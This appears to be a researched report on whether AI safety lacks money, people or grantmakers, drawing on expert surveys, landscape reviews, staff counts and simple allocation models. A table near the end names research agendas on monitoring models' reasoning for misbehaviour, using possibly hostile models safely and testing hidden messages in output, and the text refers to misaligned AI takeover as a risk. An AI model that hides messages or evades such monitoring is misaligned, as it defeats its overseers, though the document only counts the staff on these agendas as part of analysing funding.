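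In the question most closely related to funding, respondents said what percentage of effective altruism's resources should go to AI safety over the next one to two years, assuming that it currently got 30%. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 100%. If total resources stayed the same, AI safety's resources would fall by about a third at the low end and more than triple at the high end.

These percentages can't be converted into a funding gap, because the question defined resources as "talent and money". A respondent who said 50% might have wanted more researchers, more grants or both. One answered only in terms of talent, writing that at least half of the best people in movement building should focus on AI safety.

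Some respondents doubted that more money would help. One suggested 25%, less than the assumed current share, because they weren't excited about how the field was using its marginal resources, but said the figure might be above 30% if there were better ways to spend money. A few others were unsure whether extra spending on AI safety was effective compared with the alternatives. When the organisers asked what was going badly in the field, the answers included "too much funding".

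The complaint is surprising for 2023, when the LTFF was turning down projects it would have funded a year earlier. It could still be right if the field had plenty of money for mediocre research while the LTFF, one small fund, ran short. But it may also have come from a single person, since respondents listed problems without rating each other's suggestions. Justen and colleagues compare the result to a brainstorm.

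The organisers also asked whether the field should spend its resources quickly. About eight respondents preferred to pace spending because they thought opportunities would remain good for five to ten years. About five thought the next few months were especially important for policy, and four or five thought the next one to two years were important for the whole field. These views affect the size of any annual funding gap, because someone who wants to save half the money for 2030 would fund fewer projects this year than someone who wants to spend it all now, even if they agree on how good each project is.

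### AE Studio's open call

In early 2024 the company AE Studio posted *Survey for alignment researchers!* on LessWrong, with a link to a form that was supposed to take 10 to 15 minutes. For each alignment researcher who completed it, the company offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation of the respondent's choice. When a reader asked who counted as an alignment researcher, AE Studio encouraged anyone "associated with alignment" to take part.

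AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the results of a survey of about 125 alignment researchers and a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. Much of the form consisted of personality and morality tests. The published findings include views on which research was promising and how well the field was covering the possible approaches, but no estimate of how much money the field needed.

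Alignment researchers generally did not think that current research covered the plausible approaches well or was on track to solve alignment before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). They were most excited about evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and interpretability, which studies how models work internally. They were least excited about theoretical work.

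The form also asked what was neglected in alignment research, and why. AE Studio received a lot of text and had strong opinions of its own, so it used a language model to summarise the answers. Themes in the summary included poor coordination, the need for psychologists and behavioural scientists, and research on AI that works like a brain.

AE Studio concluded that neglected approaches deserved more attention, but it gave no dollar figure. The survey supports only part of this conclusion. Researchers thought the field was missing plausible approaches, but they considered theory the least promising area, and AE Studio expected the neglected approaches that interested it to count mostly as theory. Researchers who think the field lacks ideas may not want more money for those approaches. The company also had a stake in the conclusion, since it pursues neglected approaches itself and wanted funders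 to support many more safety organisations, including for-profit businesses.

A rating of how promising a cause is shouldn't determine its budget. Effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, although they expected other effective altruists to put AI risk first. AE Studio noted that actual funding was closer to this expected ranking than to their own ratings. The ratings don't show that AI safety was getting too much money, because most of these respondents still found AI risk somewhat promising, and they weren't saying where the next dollar would do the most good.

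### Who answered, and for what reason

One reader of the results had abandoned the survey because it was long and had many compulsory questions. This reader guessed that the people who finished it valued their time less and were less involved in the field. Many would be junior or not fully employed in alignment, and the "leaders" among them might run small, informal groups with little money.

AE Studio replied with a list of employers that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and METR. It added that about 80% of the alignment respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done that work for more than a year. The list is weak evidence, because an employer appears on it whether one or many of its researchers took part.

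The other two figures are better evidence that most respondents worked in the field. But a sample in which 80% have funding is a problem for a study of the funding gap. The people hurt most by a shortage of money are researchers who left the field because they couldn't get a grant, and they probably weren't reading LessWrong and filling in surveys.

The donation also attracted some unusual respondents. One said they found the survey through the Slack workspace of AI Safety Camp, a research training programme whose future funding was uncertain. They were "strongly motivated" by the $40 donation but weren't sure they had done enough research to count as an alignment researcher.

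The donation totals fit this account. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report that alignment respondents directed $3,720 to six organisations, or 93 donations of $40. AI Safety Camp received 37 of these donations, totalling $1,480. AE Studio replied that the camp had publicly asked for money, which could explain its popularity. It added that only seven of 124 participants said they were involved with the camp.

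This vote was the only part of the survey in which respondents decided where money went. The camp's supporters had an extra reason to take part, so its large share of the vote may reflect who heard about the survey more than which organisation most needed another $40.

The mix of respondents clearly affected at least one result. By the same respondent's count, about 55% of participants who had published a paper supported a pause in AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. AE Studio said its main findings held up when it filtered the sample in ways like this, and it released the data so others could check.

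### The 2026 summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism also runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. It surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2033.

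The organisers asked whether, "on the current margin", people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from "Much less" (−2) to "Much more" (+2). People using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average (+0.78), and 43 of the 59 respondents chose "More" or "Much more". Work on making the long-term future better, beyond ensuring survival, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, which much of technical AI safety tries to prevent, averaged −0.14.

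Fifty-eight people answered a separate question about which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, choosing up to three of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, with 15%, or about nine people.

Technical research ranked tenth out of 14 sub-fields, but it was only somewhat below average. If every respondent had made three choices and these had been spread evenly, about 21% would have chosen each sub-field. Respondents might also have thought technical research was extremely important but already well funded. One attendee said their answers to the allocation question mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected, and another said the right choice of sub-fields depended heavily on who was giving the money and how.

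Advocates have used the result to argue for more advocacy. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) cites the survey in support of moving effort from research to talking with policymakers. Its author runs CeSIA, a think tank that does such work, and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason. The survey shows that many attendees wanted more advocacy, but not whether advocacy groups lacked money, staff or access to politicians, because "resources" could mean any of these.

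The most quoted statement from the summit is that talent, not funding, is the binding constraint on AI safety. It comes from the organisers' summary of themes in memos that attendees had written and shared with each other, not from the survey. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote most of the summary, and the organisers checked its claims by hand. None of the published survey questions asked respondents to compare a shortage of people with a shortage of money.

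Memos can be better evidence than survey answers because people put more thought into them. But attendees chose their own topics, and the organisers didn't report how many memos discussed funding, how many disagreed or what kind of funding gap the writers had in mind. The organisers appear to have seen broad agreement in the memos that, for the field as a whole, finding suitable people was harder than finding money. This doesn't show that all 59 leaders thought there was enough money, and particular groups could still be short of it, including those doing the advocacy that many respondents wanted to expand.

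### What the summit's critics said

A commenter on the results complained of an echo chamber. They said the organisers had invited people partly for their outlook, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled them, and presented the results as the views of AI safety leaders. Several widely read memos had argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, which then got the highest score. The commenter guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

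An organiser accepted that the guest list leaned towards a particular outlook, and that some talks and popular memos had emphasised human takeover. But the organisers had recommended specific memos only at first, and soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks from AI that does what its owners want were popular, while some of the recommended memos got fewer votes. The organiser thought many people had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, but didn't have full data on this.

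Who was invited matters more than whether they read the memos before answering. Even if nobody had read one first, the organisers would still have been polling people who had been discussing similar ideas with each other for years. Checking when people answered could settle how much the memos influenced the answers, but not what people who weren't invited would have said.

Another commenter named five groups that care about existential risk but don't share the attendees' typical outlook. Three were the circles around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Pause AI and Anthropic; the others were academic machine learning researchers and people who study the social and political side of safety. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter was more worried that the event was too large for its average to represent the field's real leaders,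 and suggested checking whether the strongest critics from each group had been invited.

It's unclear how better representation would have changed the results. More people from Pause AI would presumably have raised support for advocacy, while more academics might have raised support for technical research.

The effect of people's timelines is easier to see. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for preventing misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first group averages +0.3 and the second −0.5. If 45% of respondents are in the first group, the overall average is −0.14, the same as at the summit. If 65% are, it is +0.02. With a different guest list, the result could change from "slightly less" to "slightly more" without anyone changing their mind, although in this example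 that would mean adding about 27 respondents with short timelines to the original 59.

Many AI researchers outside this circle expect AGI much later. A commenter compared the summit with a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The middle half of summit respondents put the date by which AGI is 50% likely between 2031 and 2036. By the commenter's reading of a chart, the middle half of the researchers put a similar milestone between about 2045 and some time after 2120. The definitions differ, and the researchers answered more than two years earlier, but the gap is too large to ignore when using the summit's views on AGI to decide how fast to spend money.

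### Why "more" is not an amount

The commenter who complained of an echo chamber also pointed out that respondents could read the allocation question in two ways. Some may have assumed a fixed total, so that more for one problem meant less for another, while others may have assumed the total could grow and voted for more of almost everything.

Two people who want the same division of money can then give opposite answers. Suppose a field spends $100 million, and both want to change the split to 50%, 30% and 20%. One assumes the total stays the same, and the other assumes it doubles.

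| Problem | Spending now | Wanted if the total is fixed | Wanted if the total doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned AI takeover | $60m | $50m ("Less") | $100m ("More") |
| Biological risks | $30m | $30m ("Same") | $60m ("More") |
| Human takeover using AI | $10m | $20m ("More") | $40m ("More") |

The summit's −0.14 for misaligned takeover could therefore come from respondents who wanted funding for that area to shrink, or from those who wanted it to grow more slowly than funding for other areas. The phrase "on the current margin" doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it specifies a small change but not whether the money is new or moved from elsewhere.

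Even if everyone made the same assumption about the total, an average score wouldn't measure how large an increase people wanted. For example, 59 people might rate two areas that each receive $10 million. All 59 want 10% more for area A and answer "More", so it scores +1. For area B, 20 people want ten times as much and answer "Much more", while the other 39 want no change, so it scores about +0.68. Area A scores higher, even though the average increase people want is only $1 million for area A and about $30 million for area B.

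The score mostly measures how many people agree on the direction of change. This is useful to a donor choosing between areas, but converting it into dollars would require each respondent's estimates of current spending and of the right level. Many respondents probably don't know the current level, since even people who compile lists of grants disagree about it. Someone who believes an area gets $5 million may ask for more, then change their mind after learning that it gets $50 million.

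Another approach is to ask people what they would trade. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* compares outcomes as different as video explainers and better American AI policy. If respondents think 30 videos are worth as much as some policy improvement, and the videos would cost $300,000, then they value the improvement at $300,000. This exchange rate doesn't show whether anyone has a project that could achieve the improvement for that price.

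The wording of such questions can also be unclear. One commenter on the same survey didn't know whether "creating" a good candidate for AI safety work meant recruiting and retraining someone, or included all the education and experience that made the person promising. The second is far more expensive, and it's hard to see how a grantmaker could pay for it.

### Putting dollars into the question

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists about 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area. One was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The other was that about $10 million of additional targeted investment over two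 years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements".

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, starting with people who had written important papers in each area, and 53 rated at least one area. All but one rated some area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability, which the team sees as a strong signal for funders. But the team had recruited people largely for their work in these areas and encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew. Most researchers would think their own subject was important and could make progress with $10 million.

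Few people rated each area. The area with the highest combined score, the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow, received importance ratings from three people and tractability ratings from four. If one of the three had rated its importance 4 instead of 5, it would have fallen from first place to third.

The $10 million figure came from the survey question, so it can't be used to estimate how much funding each area lacks. Twenty high-scoring areas, for example, wouldn't imply a funding gap of $200 million. Respondents didn't say whether the progress would be worth $10 million, whether a smaller sum would achieve most of it, or whether a funder was already paying for the work. O'Brien and colleagues describe independent testing for dangerous abilities and some other work as "undercapitalized relative to risk", but this is their own judgment, since neither of the statements that respondents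 rated concerned current funding.

Low tractability scores are even harder to interpret. Respondents rated eight areas, such as protecting model files from theft and understanding how models reason, as very important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. The researchers infer that these areas probably need larger, multi-year programmes. That may be right, but respondents could also have thought the problems would remain hard at any budget. Asking about $50 million and $200 million as well would have distinguished these explanations.

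Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* was the only one of these surveys to collect amounts of money. It asked the forum's attendees how much they would request if a very large new funder offered their organisation a one-year grant. The funder would keep giving until the organisation's marginal spending became "less than half as cost-effective as it is now".

The answers totalled $86.25 million, with a median of $5 million and a mean of about $7.84 million, which implies 11 organisations. Rethink Priorities averaged answers from people at the same organisation. It also left out one especially large answer, from a respondent who planned to regrant the money, to avoid double counting.

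The $86.25 million isn't a funding gap for AI safety, because the organisations at the forum mostly worked on building effective altruism, which supports several causes. They weren't typical of that group either. Five organisations that answered a separate survey had a median of only $1 million, so multiplying the forum's average by the number of organisations in the movement would greatly overstate the total.

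The question comes close to measuring an above-bar gap because it sets a minimum standard rather than only asking what people would like. But each organisation applied the standard to itself. Suppose the next dollar is worth 10 at organisation A and 4 at organisation B, and its value falls by 1 for every extra $1 million. A would stop at a value of 5, after $5 million, and B at a value of 2, after $2 million, for a total of $7 million. If a funder used a bar of 5 for both, A could still use $5 million but B would get nothing. With a bar of 2, A could use $8 million and B could use $2 million. A total of such answers therefore includes work that a funder with one bar would reject at some organisations, and omits work it would accept at others.

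Each respondent also imagined their own organisation receiving the grant, without having to consider whether the others would expand too. If all 11 tried to hire experienced managers in the same year, some would have trouble spending the money well. Together they might then be able to use less than $86.25 million, even if each answer was accurate.

Those answers were probably rough, because attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, which also asked about hiring, the value of different skills and how to divide money between causes. Two respondents later wrote that they felt rushed, and one said that many others found it very hard too. Two easy improvements would be to let organisations consult their budgets first and to ask how much they could use at two or three levels of funding for the whole field.

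Repeating the survey wouldn't necessarily show whether the gap was growing. Respondents in 2024 were much less inclined than those in 2023 to promote AI safety over other ideas in effective altruism, but Rethink Priorities cautions that this may be because the forum invited different people. Estimates of the funding gap would be even more sensitive to who was invited, because replacing an organisation that could use $1 million with one that could use $20 million would raise the total by $19 million. To measure a trend, the organisers would have to follow the same organisations from year to year and count new ones separately.

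## Estimates of which kinds of work are underfunded

Many leaders at the 2026 summit wanted more resources for advocacy, and several people have tried to work out how little it gets now. They sort the field's work into categories, estimate the money or staff in each, and compare each category's share with the share they think it should have. Better data can improve the sorting and the estimates, but the comparison still depends on a judgement about how much good each kind of work does.

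A simple model helps to separate the count from the judgement. Suppose that every doubling of an area's funding does the same amount of good, *k*. If the area already receives *S* dollars, the value of one more dollar is proportional to

*k* / *S*.

A fixed budget does the most good when this value is equal in every area, so each area's share of the money should match its share of the total *k*. Suppose a field spends $90 million on research and $10 million on advocacy.

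| Good done by doubling advocacy, compared with doubling research | Best split (research / advocacy) | Value of the next advocacy dollar, compared with the next research dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | $50m / $50m | 9 times |
| One third | $75m / $25m | 3 times |
| One ninth | $90m / $10m | The same |
| One twentieth | $95m / $5m | Less than half |

Advocacy starts with 10% of the money in every row, but the field should spend five times as much on it in the top row and half as much in the bottom row. The right amount depends on *k*, which combines how much is at stake with how much difference money can make, and nobody has measured *k* for either kind of work.

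### Dickens's landscape report

In 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Michael Dickens to review AI safety and governance and find neglected opportunities. His report covers 34 areas and lists 77 organisations. He spent three months on it, but only an hour on some topics that he thought could fill a PhD dissertation. He had no background in policy but spoke to people who worked in it.

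To save time, Dickens concentrated on advocacy about extinction risk and on AI's effects on animals instead of comparing the whole field. He chose advocacy over technical research mainly because he believed it was much more neglected, so its neglect was more an assumption of the review than a finding.

The sorting also involved value judgements. Dickens counts AI companies' safety research as support for technical work, but doesn't count their policy spending as support for the kind of advocacy he wants. He considers most of that spending counterproductive because, in his view, the companies mostly oppose safety rules. This is reasonable if he is right about the companies, but someone who liked their policy work would find advocacy less neglected.

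The report's executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, gives "quick estimates" that funding for implementation (such as advocacy, communication and drafting laws) is less than 10% of funding for all research. In the body, however, Dickens writes that he did not seriously try to estimate how much work goes into research compared with policy and advocacy, though his sense was that research gets much more.

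A footnote gives the basis for that impression. Dickens asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for a tally, and it found about twice as many researchers as policy people, with about twice the budget. He noticed that the tool miscounted some things and covered only large organisations, and that most of what it classed as AI policy was research or had nothing to do with extinction risk. He concluded that the true ratio was more lopsided than two to one.

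Dickens also cites an estimate that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Combining the two ratios gives a result close to Rethink Priorities' published figure of 10%. If technical research gets $2 for every $1 of policy work, and advocacy is a quarter of policy work, then advocacy gets $0.25 and research gets $2.75, so advocacy funding is about 9% of research funding. Rethink Priorities may have reached its figure in some other way. If it did combine these ratios, the 10% is based on an AI tool's rough tally and a count of people's job titles.

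The summary and the body differ in other places too. Dickens gives a 25–75% chance of transformative AI within five years, while the summary gives the same range for five to ten years. The summary describes the shortage of teams that can turn safety ideas into enforceable standards as a problem, but Dickens thinks a lack of standards isn't what holds regulation back. A commenter who serves on an OECD working group on AI was closer to the summary's view, writing that large companies have staff whose main job is to sit on standards bodies, while a few safety people do this work alongside everything else and often struggle to get funding for it.

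Dickens gives what he calls an extremely basic argument for funding work to make AI good for animals. He supposes an 80% chance that AI aligned with human values will be good for animals, and so a 20% chance that it won't. This work gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety (under 5%, according to the summary). If cost-effectiveness is inversely proportional to spending, the next dollar does more good here than in AI safety.

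In the model above, this amounts to giving animal work a *k* that is 20% of AI safety's. With 5% as much spending, each extra dollar would be worth four times as much as one spent on AI safety. But 20% is only the chance of a bad outcome. The comparison also depends on how bad that outcome would be relative to extinction and how much extra spending would help. If money were only a quarter as effective at solving the animal problem, the advantage would disappear.

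Dickens thinks the welfare of digital minds and the risk of a huge moral mistake are more neglected than misaligned AI, and says that some enormous problems have only one person in the world working on them. He still set these problems aside, with considerable doubt, because he saw almost no chance of solving them before transformative AI arrives.

His lists of who does what are more useful than the percentages. He names seven organisations that talk to policymakers about extinction risk, some with the equivalent of one full-time person or less on that work. He names only three that write legislation, one of them mostly defunct. That list is probably incomplete, since draft bills often stay private, but readers can correct it by naming a group he missed.

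### Three researchers for every advocate

The estimate that Dickens cites comes from Jason Green-Lowe's series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws, and later became a research manager at the training programme MATS, according to MATS's *Jason Green-Lowe*. He wrote the first post partly to raise money for CAIP, which most of the field's large funders had turned down. CAIP stopped operating in mid-2025 because it couldn't pay its staff.

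Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates working on American AI governance, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He found them on LinkedIn and on their organisations' websites. He counted titles like "fellow" and "policy analyst" as research, and titles like "communications director" as advocacy. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisations did. He left out government employees, most professors, technical researchers and people who opposed any coordinated governance of AI.

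He also left out several groups whose staff numbers he gives, so it is possible to see how much those choices matter.

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green-Lowe's own | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With CAIP's ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With 22 staff at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
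| With 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| If researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy, half as effectively | about 182 | about 66 | 2.8 |

None of these changes brings advocates close to a majority. The classification of individuals is harder to check. Green-Lowe kept his list private because many groups prefer a low profile, and he offered to show it only to people he trusted. A policy analyst who spends half the week briefing officials could easily appear on it as a full-time researcher.

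This matters because much influence on policy is hard to see. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog) attributes much of the concrete progress on the worst risks (chip export controls and companies' safety policies, for example) to dozens of people who worked mostly behind the scenes for years. Some of them presumably had research titles, and others worked in government, which Green-Lowe's count excludes.

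Green-Lowe thinks the ratio should be the other way round, because research on governance helps mainly by making advocates more effective. A surveyor is very useful to a thousand carpenters, he argues, but not to a crew of two. One way to formalise this is to suppose that *A* advocates and *R* researchers have a total influence of

*A* × *R*ᵃ,

where *a* measures how strongly research helps advocates. For a fixed number of staff, influence is greatest when there are *a* researchers per advocate. A ratio of 3.6 would then be right only if doubling the number of researchers made each advocate about 12 times as effective. That is very hard to believe, so on his own assumptions Green-Lowe has a strong case.

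The weak point is the assumption that research works only through these 56 or so advocates. A company or a government agency can read a paper without a lobbyist's help. Green-Lowe would answer that officials rarely do. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. This is good evidence that basic information wasn't reaching congressional offices, but only weak evidence that another advocate would change a vote.

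Estimates of how little advocacy gets vary widely. Advocates make up about 22% of American AI governance staff by Green-Lowe's count. Rethink Priorities put implementation at under 10% of research funding, and one of Green-Lowe's former colleagues put advocacy at under 3% of all AI safety funding. These figures can all be right because each compares advocacy with something different.

*The current bottleneck is political will* repeats the 3.6 figure and suggests that there should be at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. It also cites Dickens in support. Only Green-Lowe counted advocates, however, so the three works are not three separate findings of the same imbalance. His count is also becoming outdated. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* calls this work "often neglected", but reports that several advocacy organisations are growing or starting up.

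### Whether researchers fund other researchers

Green-Lowe argues that the imbalance exists because most grantmakers are researchers and feel more comfortable funding research. To test this, he looked up the backgrounds of staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. One person clearly had expertise in political advocacy, five were close calls and ten had minor experience. He counted each of them as 100%, 50% or 15% of an expert respectively, for a total equivalent to five experts. By similar reasoning he counted the equivalent of 19 researchers, or nearly four for every advocacy expert.

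The ratio depends heavily on five close calls, which apparently include unfilled jobs at Longview. Counting all five as political experts lowers it to 2.2, while counting them all as researchers raises it to 8.6.

People probably tend to fund what they know, but having about four researchers per expert at the funders and about three per advocate in the field isn't much evidence of bias. Both ratios could exist because AI safety grew out of a community with many researchers and few lobbyists.

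Green-Lowe sent drafts of his criticisms to all five funders. Several people corrected factual errors, but he felt nobody answered his main objection. One grant manager warned that public complaints like his could make it harder to recruit grantmakers with political experience.

He also published the rejection letters CAIP had received from funders. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had an especially high bar for lobbying groups because tax rules and political sensitivities limited the money available for them. It liked CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, and added that several other groups were doing great work and there weren't enough donors to fund them all. Longview wrote that it had found more promising work in AI policy than its donors could pay for.

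These letters are better evidence of an above-bar gap than the staff counts are. Two funders that had compared many applicants reported that good groups were going unfunded. But funders tend to be kind in rejection letters, and neither of these two estimated the size of the gap.

The LTFF's managers were less encouraging. One manager thought political advocacy in general was unpromising, and another worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that could wipe out humanity. Funders may also have had reasons they didn't want to publish. Green-Lowe's former colleague later concluded that CAIP's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, had contributed more to its closure than the colleague first believed. One group's failure to raise money is therefore weak evidence about advocacy in general.

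The dispute over conservative AI policy groups is more informative, because both sides agreed that little such work existed. Soon after the 2024 election, Muehlhauser wrote that the limit was a lack of promising opportunities, and that donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions. His team had searched for years and found only a few projects above its bar. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy hadn't met most of the people who could do good work in the area, and that Good Ventures' limited appetite for right-of-centre grants discouraged people from starting such groups. If Habryka was right, funders had partly caused the lack of good applicants, and a funder's honest report that it saw nothing to fund would understate the gap.

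### Staff estimates in technical research

The 2025 edition of the Shallow Review of technical AI safety has the most detailed breakdown of technical work. It sorts research into more than 70 agendas and estimates the full-time-equivalent staff for most of them.

| Research agenda | Estimated staff |
| --- | --- |
| Working out which parts of a model do what | 100–200 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning for misbehaviour | 10–100 |
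| Getting useful work safely from models that may be hostile | 5–50 |
| Testing whether models can hide messages in their output | 1–10 |
| Studying how the brain produces social and moral instincts, as a guide to building safe AI | 1–5 |

A range like 10 to 100 people is too wide to show whether an area has enough staff. If monitoring models' reasoning required 50 people, the area could have anywhere from a fifth to twice the staff it needs. At $300,000 per researcher, the figure the Centre for Effective Altruism used for companies in 2017, the work could cost between $3 million and $30 million a year.

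The estimates still show very large differences between areas. The low estimates for the 12 kinds of model evaluation add up to about 360 people, while the high estimates for theoretical work add up to only about 70, not counting agent foundations, which has no estimate. The evaluation total is too high because some researchers appear under several agendas, but about four fifths of it would have to be duplication for the two areas to be equal.

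Theory's small share doesn't by itself show that it is underfunded. Alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey were least excited about theory, and Open Philanthropy had judged most work on agent foundations to be below its bar. People who agree will think the small share is about right. But the Shallow Review classes most of the theoretical agendas as aimed at the worst case, in which alignment is extremely hard. Someone who expects that case could consider the small share a serious mistake.

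Staff estimates are also a poor guide to where grants are needed, because they count company employees together with people who depend on philanthropy. The review estimates that more than 100 people work on safeguards that block harmful outputs while a model is running, mostly with money from the big AI companies. That area could be well staffed overall and still have almost no independent researchers. The review usually lists an agenda's funders but not the amounts they gave, so it doesn't show how much of the work depends on philanthropy.

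### When a small share may be right

Some areas get little money because money can't achieve much in them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimates that the risk of AI takeover would fall from about 45% to about 19% if the world moved from roughly its present course to a strong international agreement with real enforcement. *The current bottleneck is political will* uses such estimates to argue for advocacy. But a donor needs to know how much a grant would raise the chance of such an agreement, which is far harder to estimate.

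The same post cites research by Broockman and Kalla, who found that ten-minute doorstep conversations shift attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The post concludes that advocates need to repeat their message many more times, though a sceptic could equally conclude that persuasion is a poor use of money.

Advocacy can also do harm, whereas a bad research grant usually just wastes money. If it does harm, *k* is negative in the model at the start of this section, and the right share is zero however little the area gets. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, fears that acting too early would lock in bad rules. *The current bottleneck is political will* replies that a high risk of catastrophe makes inaction more dangerous than a flawed law, so this disagreement is largely about how likely catastrophe is.

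Dickens accepts that some past advocacy has backfired. He thinks warnings about AI's importance encouraged people to build it, and recommends emphasising its dangers instead. He cites studies in which peaceful protests increased public support, and infers that tamer forms of advocacy are also unlikely to backfire. He admits he has no direct evidence for this, and that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default.

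Returns can also fall quickly in a small area. Opinion polls cost little compared with research, but Dickens thinks there are already many of them. If people were worried about AI last year, it isn't very useful to learn that they are still worried this year. He thinks open letters have been quite helpful, but there are already several of those too. Doubling the money for either might do little good, even though each gets a tiny share of the funding.

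Legal limits could also explain much of advocacy's small share of funding, without any bias among grantmakers. Green-Lowe's former colleague estimates that restrictions on funding 501(c)(4) lobbying groups make about 38% of American giving unavailable to them.

It doesn't show that the share is right, however. A small share can be sensible for foundations and still leave good opportunities for individual donors. If the law keeps foundations away from good lobbying groups, those groups may be an unusually good use of money for someone who can give to them. Dickens makes a similar point about protests, which he thinks are better suited to individual donors because money from a large funder could make them look staged.

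## Telling a shortage of money from a shortage of people

An area can get little money because donors won't pay for the work, because few people can do it, or because no grantmaker has had time to look at it. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether more good work would happen if the field's money doubled tomorrow. If so, money is the limit; otherwise, most of the extra money would go unspent until the field found more grantmakers or more people to do the work.

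Let *M* be the money available in a year, *G* the number of grantmakers, *g* the amount each can place, *P* the number of people able to do good work, and *c* the yearly cost of each. The amount that funders can usefully spend is then

min(*M*, *gG*, *cP*).

Suppose a field has $1 billion, 50 grantmakers who can each place $12 million, and 3,000 capable people who cost $300,000 each.

| Change | Money | Grantmakers can place | People can use | Useful spending |
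| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1bn | $600m | $900m | $600m |
| Twice the money | $2bn | $600m | $900m | $600m |
| Twice the grantmakers | $1bn | $1.2bn | $900m | $900m |
| Twice the people | $1bn | $600m | $1.8bn | $600m |
| Twice the grantmakers and the people | $1bn | $1.2bn | $1.8bn | $1bn |

Here, doubling the money does not increase useful spending, and doubling the number of grantmakers increases it by only half, because the field then runs out of people to fund. If the number of grantmakers and the number of people to fund both double, money becomes the limit.

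These limits are less rigid in practice. Higher pay can draw people from other fields, and grantmakers can check proposals less thoroughly or spend their time looking for founders. The limits also differ between kinds of work, so technical research could have money to spare in a year when local campaign groups have none to spare.

### What each shortage looks like

| Limit | Evidence that would reveal it |
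| --- | --- |
| Money | Funders approve projects they can't pay for, or raise their bars to save cash |
| Grantmaker capacity | Good applications wait for months while budgets go unspent, and extra staff lead to more grants of similar quality |
| People able to do the work | Careful reviewers find few proposals above the bar, and groups with money in the bank can't fill jobs |

Projects can go unfunded whether the limit is money, grantmakers' time or capable people. A good proposal may get no grant because the fund is empty or because nobody has read it. Where capable people are scarce, funders will still receive and reject plenty of weak proposals. The number of rejections is therefore weak evidence of the cause, and applicants often can't tell either.

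One funder can be short of money in the same year that another is short of staff. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for grants to save money, while Open Philanthropy had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical safety.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

In March 2026, Julian Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He called this a "20 minute low-confidence estimate". Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles would raise the total to perhaps 70 to 90.

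Hazell, who had just finished two and a half years of making AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the funding bar get rejected or wait too long, mostly because staff had no time to evaluate them properly. This is first-hand evidence of a funding gap that more money wouldn't close, but Hazell doesn't say how many proposals there were or what they would have cost.

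Dividing Manifund's totals by his estimate of the number of grantmakers gives $9 million to $19 million per grantmaker in 2025, and $31 million to $62 million in 2026 if that number stayed the same. Workload depends more on the number of grants than on their size, so these amounts may not be too much for one person to handle. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution probably took much less time than 1,600 grants of $100,000 would have.

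Marcus Abramovitch, a commenter on a later post about grantmakers, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He assumed 50 grantmakers and about 1,400 people working on AI safety, or 28 people per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would handle only about three organisations, and many of those need just a renewal. Some of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

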